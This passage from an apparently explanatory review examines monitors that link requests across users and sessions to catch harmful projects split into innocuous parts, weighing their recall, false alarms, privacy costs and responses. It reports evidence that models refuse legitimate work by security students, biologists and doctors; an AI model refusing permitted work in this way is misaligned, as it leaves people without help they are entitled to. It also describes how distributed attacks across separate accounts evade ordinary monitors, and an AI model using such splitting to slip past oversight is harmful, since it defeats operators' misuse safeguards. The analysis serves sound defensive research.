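For comparison, the researchers replaced the retrieved neighbours with five true companions chosen at random. Llama-3.1-8B's recall barely changed, at 77.5%, but the paper's figures imply that its false-positive rate fell from 9.0% to about 5%. Qwen3-14B's false-positive rate fell from 3.5% to under 1%. So questions from other projects probably caused a large share of the false positives. Even with the right companions, the four guard models still missed between 22% and 38% of harmful questions, so better retrieval alone would not be enough. All four models are small, and a stronger one might miss fewer.

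The recall figures may also be too high. More than half of the test questions belonged to harmful projects, so a neighbour from the wrong harmful project could still lead the guard model to the right label. In real traffic, nearly every wrong neighbour would be innocuous. The false-positive rates would also be a serious problem there. If one question in 1,000 belonged to a harmful project and Llama's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct.

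### Look-alikes in real traffic

In a second test, Liao and colleagues hid the questions among 50,000 real user messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They measured how often a question's nearest neighbour came from the same project.

IntentAlign-MiniLM succeeded for 95.7% of questions, compared with 89.3% for the best general model. These results may partly reflect writing style, since the test questions came from one dataset and could easily have stood out from ordinary users' messages. When the researchers added all the questions from 24 other projects in the same dataset, IntentAlign-MiniLM's success rate fell to 91.0%.

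Similar questions asked for other reasons hurt retrieval much more than the volume of traffic did, and a large service will have many such questions. When the researchers added the five most similar questions from other projects for each test question, IntentAlign-MiniLM's success rate fell to 77.2%. They had used IntentAlign-MiniLM itself to choose the added questions, which made the test especially hard for that model, but it still did better than the best general model, which scored 73.0%.

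With both kinds of distractor in the bank, the five embedding models tested ranked the right project first for 88.0% to 95.7% of benign questions but for only 51.3% to 62.2% of harmful ones. Overall accuracy therefore hides poor performance on the questions the monitor is meant to catch. One possible reason for the gap is that the dataset's harmful projects resemble one another more closely than its benign projects do.

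### Clustering requests as they arrive

Anthropic uncovered the 2025 espionage campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions, but only after the attackers had begun. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried to make such connections quickly enough to refuse a request. Comparing each new request with every earlier one would be too slow for live traffic, so their system compares it with a much smaller number of clusters of earlier requests.

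1. An ordinary monitor reads the current conversation and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a vector $e_t$. The system finds the nearest cluster, $j^* = \arg\max_j \langle e_t, c_j\rangle$, where $c_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$.
3. If the similarity reaches a set threshold, the conversation joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
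4. Each cluster stores suspicious conversations, sorted by score and without duplicates.
5. A judge model reads the current conversation alongside the most suspicious ones in its cluster, and decides whether to refuse the request. This happens only if the current score is high but not high enough for an outright refusal, or if the cluster's highest scores add up to more than a set amount.

Each cluster's store holds similar conversations from many accounts, so several mildly suspicious requests can together trigger a review that none of them would have triggered alone.

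To test the system, the researchers built an attack in which a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, directed GPT-5.2 agents working in separate accounts. On a set of hard cybersecurity exercises, the weaker model solved none by itself and up to 40% with the agents' help. An ordinary monitor caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught an attack confined to a single conversation.

Brown and colleagues then mixed the attacks into benign conversations with coding agents and web assistants. They used GPT-4.1 mini as both the ordinary monitor and the judge. Below, recall is the share of attacks in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign conversations with a refusal.

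| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering, looser thresholds | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Ordinary, looser threshold | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Clustering did better at every comparable setting, but false alarms were still common. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, about 400 of the 27,200 benign conversations received a refusal. Even if the monitor caught all 272 harmful conversations, its precision could be no higher than about 40%.

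The system also caught attacks sooner. The researchers measured delay as the number of harmful steps before a refusal, and counted a missed attack at its full length. At the looser setting, the delay was 25.4 steps, compared with 37.2 for an ordinary monitor that caught 68.3% of attacks. Part of this improvement comes from missing fewer attacks. Twenty-five steps is still a long delay for a project that needs only a few answers, although agents break their work into much smaller steps than people do when asking questions.

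For about 99% of requests, the system took roughly as long as the ordinary monitor, because it rarely called the judge. The delay affected the small share of users whose requests looked suspicious or resembled suspicious requests from others.

Brown and colleagues report that clustering's advantage narrows as benign traffic becomes very large. An ordinary monitor judges each conversation alone, so extra traffic does not change its recall or false-positive rate. In a clustering system, extra traffic adds benign conversations to each cluster, and some of them will look slightly suspicious, take places in the store and trigger reviews. With 10 benign conversations per harmful one, the system caught 81% to 87% of attacks at a false-positive rate of about 2% to 3%. With 100 per harmful one, the false-positive rate was 4.3% when it caught 85%. Large services probably have far more than 100 benign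 conversations for each harmful one.

The ordinary monitor in this comparison was also weak by the standards of late 2026. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign validation data, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in agents' work, compared with 72.7% for a monitor running on Kimi K3. A better ordinary monitor might close some of the gap with clustering, but it would also improve the scores that the clustering system depends on, so the gap could narrow or widen.

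### Mistakes found by attacking the system

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the clustering system, with full access to its scores and cluster assignments. They found both kinds of grouping error. The system sometimes split requests from one attack across neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. It also kept ambiguous conversations in a cluster's memory too long, which caused false alarms for later users.

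The researchers responded to the first problem by letting a request draw on several related clusters instead of one. For the second, they removed duplicates and showed the judge only the most suspicious entries. They did not report how often either error occurred after these changes.

Unexpectedly, the system in the exercise also became better at catching ordinary jailbreaks as related attempts accumulated, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt even when they changed accounts. These attempts are easier to detect than a decomposition because they resemble one another and each one is already somewhat suspicious.

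### Passing a verdict from one request to another

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the service has no usable account information, only a stream of text from all users. It turns each request into two embeddings. One comes from an unmodified general-purpose model and represents the request's ordinary meaning. The other comes from a model trained to recognise parts of the same harmful project.

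The training has two parts, attraction and repulsion. For each harmful request $i$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{j \neq i} e^{z_i \cdot z_j/\tau}},$$

where $z_i$ is the request's embedding and $P(i)$ contains the other requests from the same harmful project. These attract one another. Everything else in the batch, including all the benign requests, appears only in the denominator and pushes the harmful request away. Unlike in IntentAlign-MiniLM, the parts of a benign project do not attract one another. When the researchers tried a version in which they did, it performed much worse.

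The training data also included an explicit statement of each harmful aim, though the test traffic never does. Two parts of a project may have little in common, but both are related to the aim, so pulling each part towards the statement of the aim also brings the parts closer together.

When a new request arrives, TwinGate first looks for an earlier request with nearly the same ordinary meaning. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier decision. Otherwise, it compares the new request's trained embedding with those of all earlier requests and blocks the new request if any of them is close enough.

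Suppose someone asks about ticket holograms on Monday. No earlier request is close to it, so TwinGate allows it. On Thursday, a different person asks about selling tickets on a resale site. If the trained model places the two questions close together, TwinGate blocks the second. It doesn't check whether the two answers would be enough for forgery, or whether the same person asked both questions. Later requests in nearly the same words get the same decisions, so the resale question is blocked again and the hologram question is still answered.

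This inheritance is meant to reduce false alarms. Each repeat of a popular harmless question lies very close to the last, so without inheritance, the repeat could look like another part of a harmful project. But inheritance also means that one wrong decision can affect many people.

Sun and colleagues tested TwinGate on projects that were not in its training data. It blocked at least one request from about 77% of harmful projects, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. The first block came at request 2.65 on average, so the attacker had usually received one or two answers by then. Requiring two close neighbours instead of one lowered recall to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%. A monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests had a false-positive rate above 10%.

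These figures are more credible because the same models split both the harmful and the benign projects, which made writing style less likely to reveal which were harmful, and because TwinGate judged each request without seeing later ones. But the researchers had removed any benign request that a guard model flagged as unsafe. That would exclude some of the people most likely to suffer false alarms, such as a locksmith or a security teacher whose legitimate question sounds worrying. The recall figure also counts a project as caught after a single block, even if the attacker obtains every other part.

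If nearly all the traffic were benign, a false-positive rate of 0.2% would wrongly block about 170,000 requests a day on a service that handles 1,000 a second.

TwinGate handles more than 1,700 requests a second on four GPUs, compared with about 200 for guard models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Memory is more of a constraint. One 40-gigabyte GPU can store about 6 million past requests, which is only 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests a second. Merging similar old entries allowed the system to work almost as well while storing only a quarter as many entries as there were requests, but at that ratio the same GPU would still cover less than seven hours. Covering a project spread over several weeks would take much more hardware.

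### Merging strangers and splitting projects

The three systems depend on different properties of the traffic.

| System | What it needs in order to connect a harmful project's requests | What leads to a block or flag |
|---|---|---|
| IntentAlign-MiniLM | Some companions among the nearest few requests in a stored bank | A guard model finds a harmful task in the combination |
| Online clustering | Requests that resemble one another, several of them slightly suspicious | A judge finds signs of misuse across conversations |
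| TwinGate | Requests that resemble parts of the harmful projects used in training | One close neighbour, or an earlier block on nearly the same request |

Online clustering suits hacking tasks, because the parts of an attack often concern the same software or files. It is a poor fit for the ticket project, because its general-purpose embeddings would probably put the four questions in four different clusters, each full of innocuous questions on the same subject, and the judge would have no reason to look at any of them. The two trained systems are more likely to connect the questions, but they also have more ways to link unrelated users by mistake.

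IntentAlign-MiniLM might retrieve a volunteer's question about ticket designs, a photographer's about printing and a fan's about resale sites. The guard model receives only the text of the questions, with no indication that they came from three people. The questions fit together as one project, so the instruction to call unrelated topics benign would not help. Liao and colleagues warn that their system may block honest users by combining unrelated past questions into an apparent plot.

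Online clustering is more likely to merge people who are doing the same thing. Its judge treats repeated offensive steps in different sessions as strong evidence of systematic misuse. The harmful tasks in the experiment were the kind of exercises students and hobbyists use to learn about security, and the researchers treated them as misuse only for the test. Thirty students working on the same exercise from separate accounts could look much like a distributed attack. The benign traffic consisted mostly of ordinary software and web tasks, so the reported false-positive rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen.

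An operator can usually miss fewer related requests only by grouping more unrelated ones, or the reverse. Retrieving more neighbours of a question finds more related questions but also more unrelated ones. In a clustering system, a lower threshold for joining a cluster splits up fewer projects but puts more unrelated users together. TwinGate's similarity threshold involves the same trade-off.

Better embeddings could improve this trade-off only up to a point. If a forger and a photographer ask about home printing in the same words, any of these models gives both requests the same embedding, so the text alone cannot put one in the forgery group and leave the other out. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* later tested adapted versions of TwinGate and online clustering against such matched benign requests. Neither blocked any attacks within the paper's strict limits on false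 alarms, although the clustering system had a very small judge model and TwinGate received only the start of each request.

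## What the inference costs legitimate users

Limits on false alarms have to be strict because nearly everyone who uses a large AI service is honest. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a million conversations would include 100 harmful ones. The purpose monitor that Pramod and colleagues ran on Gemma 4 26B-A4B had a recall of 95.6% with a false-positive rate of at most 10%, so it would catch about 96 of the harmful conversations and wrongly flag up to about 100,000 benign ones. The online clustering system, at the setting with 65.8% recall and a 1.47% false-positive rate, would catch about 66 and wrongly flag about 14,700.

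With base rate $\pi$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

| Share of conversations that are harmful | Precision, purpose monitor | Precision, online clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90.5% | 97.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.8% | 31.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.45% |

Many benchmarks are close to the first row, and a large service is probably closer to the last. For half of all flags to be correct, $f$ has to be about $r\pi$. In the illustration, the purpose monitor's false-positive rate would have to be just under 0.01%, a thousandth of the limit the researchers allowed.

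False-positive rates measured on a benchmark may not hold in real traffic. Alfano and colleagues' activation monitor, with its threshold set to flag 5% of benign validation data, flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions but 6.9% of benign records from real deployments. It also flagged about 19% of benign records from Gray Swan, a company that tests models by attacking them, though that estimate has a wide margin of error.

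### What counts as one mistake

Studies also differ in what they count as a case, so their error rates are not interchangeable.

| Monitor | Harmful cases are | Benign cases are |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose monitor | Conversations | Conversations |
| Suspicion buffer | Users | Users |
| Online clustering | Attacks spread over several accounts | Conversations |
| TwinGate | Projects | Requests |

Sun and colleagues report TwinGate's false-positive rate, under 0.2%, per request, so it can't be compared directly with online clustering's 1.47%. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.2% per request would give an honest user about a 4% chance of at least one block in a conversation of 20 requests. The illustration above also mixes units. It applies 65.8%, the share of whole attacks that the clustering system caught, to 100 harmful conversations, so it gives only a rough idea of how many the system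 would find.

A monitor's false-positive rate can vary widely at the same threshold, depending on whether it is measured by passage or by whole record of an agent's work. Alfano and colleagues' monitor flagged 10.8% of benign passages but 5.4% of benign records. The passage rate is presumably higher because it includes harmless passages inside harmful records. The researchers set the threshold by record because a single false flag can interrupt a whole session.

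### How errors add up over time

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the risk of a false alarm as the probability that a monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. Measured this way, the risk grows with every step. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of benign conversations and its errors are independent, an honest user's chance of at least one false flag in 1,000 conversations is

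$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

Someone who starts ten conversations a day reaches 1,000 in a little over three months. At the 1% rate considered earlier, 100 conversations carried the same risk of at least one wrongful flag, so cutting the rate tenfold only lets the user have ten times as many conversations at that risk. To keep the risk at 1% over 1,000 conversations, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one conversation in 100,000.

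Heavy users are at greater risk of false alarms, and a false-alarm rate per request can hide this. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which proposes a way to catch people who try to copy a model by collecting its answers, acknowledges the problem and also reports false alarms over simulated sessions of 50 queries.

A monitor's errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose a million honest users have 1,000 conversations each, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Spread at random, those million false flags would reach about 632,000 people, most of them once or twice. If the same number of flags all fell on 1% of users, the false-positive rate would be unchanged, but each of those 10,000 people would have 100 conversations flagged, or one in ten, and nobody else would have any.

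### Who sends matched benign requests

Mistaken inferences tend to affect people whose ordinary needs overlap with those of a harmful project. Some are trying to prevent the harm, like a fraud investigator or the fan who wants to spot a fake ticket. Others, like the school-play volunteer, need the same capability for something unrelated. Students, journalists and novelists also ask about harmful things without planning to do them.

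*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) gives a clear example. Its methods look for groups of accounts that one operator is using to copy a model. In the main tests, one method made no mistakes in 2,000 checks of access keys belonging to independent users. But a company that spreads one queue of work over several keys looks exactly like a copying campaign, and the method detects it just as readily. If there are $b$ such companies for every $c$ campaigns, then

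$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{1 + b/c}.$$

Precision is 50% with one company per campaign and 1% with 100 companies. The ticket example uses the same formula, with 20 event organisers for every forger.

An overall false-positive rate can almost completely hide this kind of error. If one in 1,000 benign requests is a matched benign request, a monitor that blocked all of those and nothing else would have a false-positive rate of only 0.1%. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* therefore measures block rates separately for matched benign requests and unrelated traffic.

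### Abuse survivors and abusers

Someone who suspects a former partner of tracking their phone needs to know what tracking tools can do and how to find them. An abuser may ask about the same tools. NYU Tandon's *AI Chatbots Often Give Unsafe or Incomplete Advice to Survivors* reports on a study of the help chatbots give people facing this kind of abuse, including spyware, location tracking and abusers who control their accounts. Mehrotra (2026), in *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts*, describes how chatbots could also help stalkers spy on victims. Refusing every question about tracking would reduce the help that stalkers get, but it would also reduce the help for survivors, which is already often incomplete.

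Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *HRGuard*, tested how well a monitor can tell the two sides apart in a related setting, emotional manipulation. They wrote 1,000 synthetic dialogues of five user turns, half from people trying to manipulate someone and half from people who might be victims. Their monitor keeps a running score,

$$c_t = \max(0,\ 0.85\,c_{t-1} + r_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the risk in the current turn. Earlier risk fades but still counts, so several mildly worrying turns can add up to a block. Signs that the assistant is giving protective advice lower the score.

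In the main tests, the researchers told the system which users were potential victims, and it never blocked them. They then repeated the test without this information, using two of the models that wrote the assistant's replies. The system caught as many manipulators as before, about 99% with a Llama model and 93% with a DeepSeek model, but it also blocked 7.6% and 5.2% of the victims, respectively. If victims asking for help outnumbered manipulators 20 to 1, about 60% of the people blocked with the Llama model would be victims.

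The error could be larger for questions about tracking tools. Tan and colleagues' manipulators asked for increasingly detailed plans, while their victims asked how to recognise or document pressure. If a manipulator and a victim both ask how a particular tracker works, a monitor has much less information to tell them apart.

### When earlier messages help

Knowing a user's purpose can also help an assistant answer honest people. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of conversations with different first messages and the same, or nearly the same, later questions. In one pair, about a photo of people near a cliff edge, the user in the harmful version first asks about the best place to push someone off, while the user in the benign version asks about safety precautions. Both then ask which parts of the rock might give way, and a model that read only that question would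 have to treat them alike.

The researchers used GPT-5-mini to grade safety in the harmful conversations and helpfulness in the benign ones on a scale of 1 to 5. They also tested whether each model could pick the user's purpose from four descriptions.

| Model | Safety, harmful version | Helpfulness, benign version | Harmful purpose identified | Benign purpose identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.50 | 4.15 | 94.3% | 86.8% |
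| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.50 | 3.70 | 94.5% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.00 | 2.75 | 96.0% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.76 | 3.66 | 95.4% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.85 | 3.65 | 87.8% | 86.1% |

All five models were better at recognising harmful purposes than benign ones. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the most harmful purposes but missed more than a quarter of the benign ones, and it was the least helpful to benign users. GPT-5.2 did best on both safety and helpfulness, so being careful with harmful users did not require being unhelpful to benign ones. Newer models may do better, but these pairs are easier than many real cases because the first message reveals the purpose, unlike the ticket forger's first message.

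### Security professionals

People who defend computer systems have to discuss attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which US student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused or gave only vague help on 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for hardening systems against attack and 34.3% for analysing malicious software. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

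Explaining a legitimate purpose did not seem to help. When students mentioned the competition or otherwise said they had permission, the refusal rate was 21.8%, compared with 11.6% when they did not. Students may have given explanations mainly for their most sensitive requests. But when the researchers reworded refused requests to remove the explanation, the rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop could come from retrying refused requests.

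A claim of permission should raise suspicion only if attackers make it more often than defenders do. Attackers may do so in the jailbreaks that developers use in training, but they did not in a competition where everyone had permission. Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B), so the exact rates are out of date.

*ADR* (2026) reports more recent figures from a system that monitors AI agents inside a company. Analysts reviewed the sessions it sent them and judged 34% to be real problems and 49% to be false positives. In the other 17%, the system had correctly recognised attack activity, but nobody meant any harm. Most of these sessions came from the company's security testers, whose job is to attack its systems. The false positives were mostly long, complicated sessions, such as work on large codebases.

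A third of these alerts were correct, far more than in the opening illustration, partly because the company was looking for something common. Exposed passwords and other credentials were the most frequent real problem, while most kinds of attack were extremely rare.

### Biologists and doctors

How often biologists are refused depends heavily on which model they use. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 19 leading models the same biological research prompts in May 2026 and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. It scored the models with Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate, so refusing more often did not mean separating harmful prompts from legitimate ones more accurately. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting prompts that could serve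 both research and harm. At least some of the refusals biologists face therefore add no safety.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that, across 16 combinations of models and agent software, agents refused a significant share of routine biology tasks, often because of particular words, and still failed to recognise many concealed threats.

Medical questions can set off refusals too. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Fable 5 refused standard cases of inherited metabolic disease and routine medical school exam questions on anatomy and pharmacology. The refusal rates were well above the average Anthropic reports for its safeguards, which is under 5% of sessions. Both could be correct, because Anthropic's figure covers sessions in general while the study used only biomedical questions, but the average is a poor guide to what a doctor will experience.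 The study could not determine whether Anthropic's biology classifier or something else caused the refusals.

Most of these refusals were responses to a single request, so better inference about purpose might prevent some of them. A medical student whose account contains months of coursework has given the service good evidence of an ordinary purpose, but the service can use it only if it keeps the history.

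### Keeping and searching histories

False flags affect some users, but a monitor that uses conversation histories has to store and search everyone's. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and for that reason treat false positives as an ethical question. Staff reviewing every conversation flagged by the purpose monitor in the opening illustration would read about 1,000 benign conversations for each harmful one. Reviewing all the flagged conversations at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours.

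Other people may also obtain a stored history. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted. Hackers might steal the records. For a survivor whose abuser controls the account, a saved conversation about finding a tracker or leaving home could be more dangerous than a refusal.

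An operator can reduce these risks by deleting histories sooner, but it will then miss projects that unfold slowly. Keeping summaries instead of full conversations means storing less text, but not necessarily less sensitive text, since a few lines summarizing a year of someone's questions may reveal more than any one conversation. Linking accounts to real identities would help a monitor combine the right requests, but *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* notes that this reduces access and privacy.

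Some users will avoid sensitive questions if they know that a monitor is reading them. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell significantly after June 2013, when news reports revealed how extensively the US government monitored the internet. Reading those articles was legal, and most readers presumably had ordinary reasons. A company's monitor may worry people less than a government agency does, so the size of that fall is a poor guide to what would happen with chatbots. But people also ask chatbots about illness, debt and abuse, and a monitor's false-positive rate doesn't count those who decide not to ask.

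### The mosaic argument

US courts have dealt with a similar problem for decades under the name "mosaic theory", the idea that harmless pieces of information can reveal something sensitive when combined. The government has used it to defend secrecy, and opponents of surveillance have used it to defend privacy.

In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued, alleging that the government had intercepted their messages. The government refused to confirm or deny this, and a federal appeals court accepted the refusal, comparing intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of apparently innocuous pieces. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of researchers and institutions from an old programme of experiments on controlling human behaviour, partly because small details can help an adversary work out larger secrets.

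David Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) accepts that harmless records can become harmful when combined. Pozen objects that agencies have applied the theory in ways nobody can disprove. Almost any record could complete some mosaic, so agencies can use the theory to justify withholding almost anything.

An AI company could make the same mistake by refusing to explain colour printing because the answer could complete a forgery. That reasoning would also justify refusing questions about paper, photography or postage. A refusal is more defensible if the company can identify the harmful project, what the user already has, and why this user is likely to be pursuing it. A capability ledger can supply the first two, but the third requires evidence about the user's purpose.

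The privacy version of the argument developed in cases about location tracking. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), police had followed a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks. The appeals court ruled that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, because a month of movements reveals much more than any single trip. The Supreme Court reviewed the case as *United States v. Jones* (2012) and agreed that there had been a search. The majority's reason was that police had attached a device to the car, but five justices expressed concern about long-term tracking itself. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court ruled that the government had carried out a search when it obtained at least seven days of a person's location records from phone companies.

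In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), Orin Kerr argues that courts should reject the theory, largely because it is hard to decide how much surveillance is too much and which kinds to add together. An AI company faces the same difficulty when deciding how long to keep users' histories.

The Fourth Amendment limits the government, so these rulings do not stop a company from searching its own records. But their reasoning about what a search can reveal still applies. A monitor can infer forgery from four ordinary questions only because the questions reveal more together than they do separately. Combined questions can also suggest a pregnancy, a failing marriage or a plan to leave a job. A company cannot consistently argue that combining requests can expose a harmful project but has little effect on privacy.

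### When the costs may be worth it

The case for accepting these costs is that some harms are extremely large. Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged user has a harmful purpose, $H$ the harm if the project succeeds, $q$ the share of that harm that acting on the flag would prevent, and $C$ the cost to an honest user of a false flag. Acting on a flag is worthwhile on average if

$$p\,q\,H > (1-p)\,C.$$

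Suppose that $C$ is 20 dollars and $q$ is one half. In the opening illustration, the purpose monitor's 100,000 false flags would cost honest users 2 million dollars. To justify that cost, the 96 harmful projects it caught would have to threaten an average of about 42,000 dollars in harm each. For the clustering system, which raised fewer false flags, the average would be about 9,000 dollars. Most ticket frauds would probably threaten less than that.

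Using the purpose monitor instead of the clustering system would catch 30 more harmful projects but would also produce about 85,000 more false flags. That would be worthwhile only if each of those projects could cause more than about $114,000 in harm. An operator should therefore accept more false flags for more dangerous capabilities, instead of using one threshold for everything.

A pandemic could cost trillions of dollars. Suppose that one conversation in 100 million belongs to a project to cause one, and that acting on a correct flag prevents 1% of the expected harm. The purpose monitor would wrongly flag about 10 million conversations for each such project, at a cost of 200 million dollars. The false flags would be worthwhile if the project's expected harm exceeded about 21 billion dollars.

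This calculation has the weakness that Pozen found in the secrecy cases. If $H$ is large enough, almost any suspicion justifies almost any restriction. Nobody can check the estimate of $p$ or $q$, and $q$ may be close to zero if the user could easily get the same answer elsewhere.

Wrongly flagging a user can also do much more than 20 dollars of harm. A refusal might delay a vaccine researcher by weeks or leave a hospital's computers exposed during an attack. Blocking people who are working to prevent a harm can make that harm more likely, and an operator has to subtract this added risk from the monitor's benefit.

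The operator can reduce the total burden on legitimate users by monitoring only the few subjects where the possible harm is very large. If one conversation in 1,000 concerns such a subject and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of those, there will be about 100 false flags per million conversations instead of 100,000. Nearly all of these will affect specialists, who may have few alternatives. A clarifying question will burden them much less than a closed account.

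## Acting on a suspicion

How sure an operator needs to be depends on what it does next. The inequality for acting on a flag compared one action with doing nothing. When several actions are available, the operator should compare each one with the next mildest. If $a$ is the milder action and $b$ the more severe, $b$ is better when

$$p\,(q_b - q_a)\,H > (1-p)\,(C_b - C_a),$$

where $p$ and $H$ mean the same as before, and each action has its own $q$ (the share of harm prevented) and $C$ (the cost to an honest user).

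Suppose a ticket forgery would cost buyers $2,000. The costs and shares below are invented.

| Action | Cost to an honest user | Share of harm prevented | Better than the next mildest action if the probability of forgery exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask what the tickets are for | $0.50 | 10% | 0.25% |
| Withhold the answer that completes the set | $10 | 40% | 1.6% |
| Suspend the account | $300 | 50% | 59% |

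After the four ticket questions, the probability of forgery is 4.8%, and the operator should withhold the last answer. After the request to match another organisation's tickets, the probability is 71%, which is high enough to justify suspension. An operator that compared suspension only with doing nothing would suspend people once the probability reached 23%, even though withholding one answer would prevent nearly as much harm at a thirtieth of the cost.

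The next table lists the main options, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Action | What a wrongly suspected user loses | What a determined offender loses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in less detail | Some useful detail, perhaps without noticing | Little, if the detail is easy to find |
| Ask what the request is for | A little time and privacy | The time it takes to invent a story |
| Withhold the completing step | One answer | That answer, until they find it elsewhere |
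| Refuse | All help with the task | This service's help, for now |
| Send to human review | Privacy | Secrecy, if the reviewer sees enough to recognise the project |
| Require proof of identity or profession | Privacy, and access if they have no proof | Anonymity, or the price of false credentials |
| Suspend the account | Their work, and a service they may depend on | The time it takes to open another account |
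| Inform the authorities | Possibly a police visit or an investigation | Possibly the whole project, and their freedom |

The harm to honest users rises fairly steadily down the table, but the harm to offenders does not. For example, suspension can hurt a small business that relies on one account far more than it hurts a criminal who has twenty.

### Giving part of an answer, or none

A less detailed answer works well when honest and harmful users need different details, as a fan and a forger do when they ask about holograms. It works badly for a question about home printing, because a forger and a school-play volunteer need the same details. If the assistant leaves something out, it should tell the user, because an honest user who doesn't know something is missing can't explain why they need it.

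To withhold the step that would complete a harmful task, a model needs a record of what the user already has, and it has to act in time. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis by Cisco's security research group Talos, draws on prompt logs that attackers left on computers. One person asked for a tool to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test their own defences. The model objected more strongly as the real use became clear, but it had already supplied the basic tool.

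A refusal prevents little if the user can get the same help elsewhere. Talos saw one attacker abandon a model that refused and finish the job with one that had no such safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a platform for life scientists whose developer built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

### Asking what the request is for

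An honest user can often clear up a suspicion in one sentence. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) measured how 14 models respond to such clarifications. The study began with 398 requests that look harmful but have an innocent purpose. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and later explains that they are taking a marketing course.

For each request, the researchers made a checklist of about 18 pieces of information that would serve the innocent purpose, leaving out anything that could enable harm. They simulated 5,970 conversations, in which the model replied four times on average. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the user's follow-up messages from a script that combined seven moves.

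In three of the moves, the user clarifies the purpose by explaining it, asking again with the purpose included, or turning to a related subject that serves it. In two others, the user challenges the model without adding information, by objecting to the refusal or rewording the request. The remaining two are stalling ("let me think") and brief acknowledgement ("I see, okay").

The table shows the share of the checklist that six of the models supplied. The last column gives the share of conversations with a harmful reply, first counting only the opening reply and then every reply in a conversation with clarification.

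| Model | First reply | Single reply, purpose stated at once | Whole conversation, no clarification | Whole conversation, with clarification | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 28.5% | 49.9% | 7.9% → 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 42.8% | 65.4% | 4.3% → 22.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 15.3% | 52.5% | 5.6% → 28.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 31.4% | 57.4% | 18.1% → 51.6% |
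| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 49.6% | 75.2% | 9.4% → 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6% | 67.6% | 44.1% | 66.3% | 24.9% → 65.8% |

All of the 14 models except DeepSeek-V3.1 gave more of the useful information over a conversation with clarification than in a single reply to a user who stated the purpose at once. Some of this advantage comes from having more replies, but clarifying still added between 17 and 37 percentage points compared with conversations of the same length without clarification.

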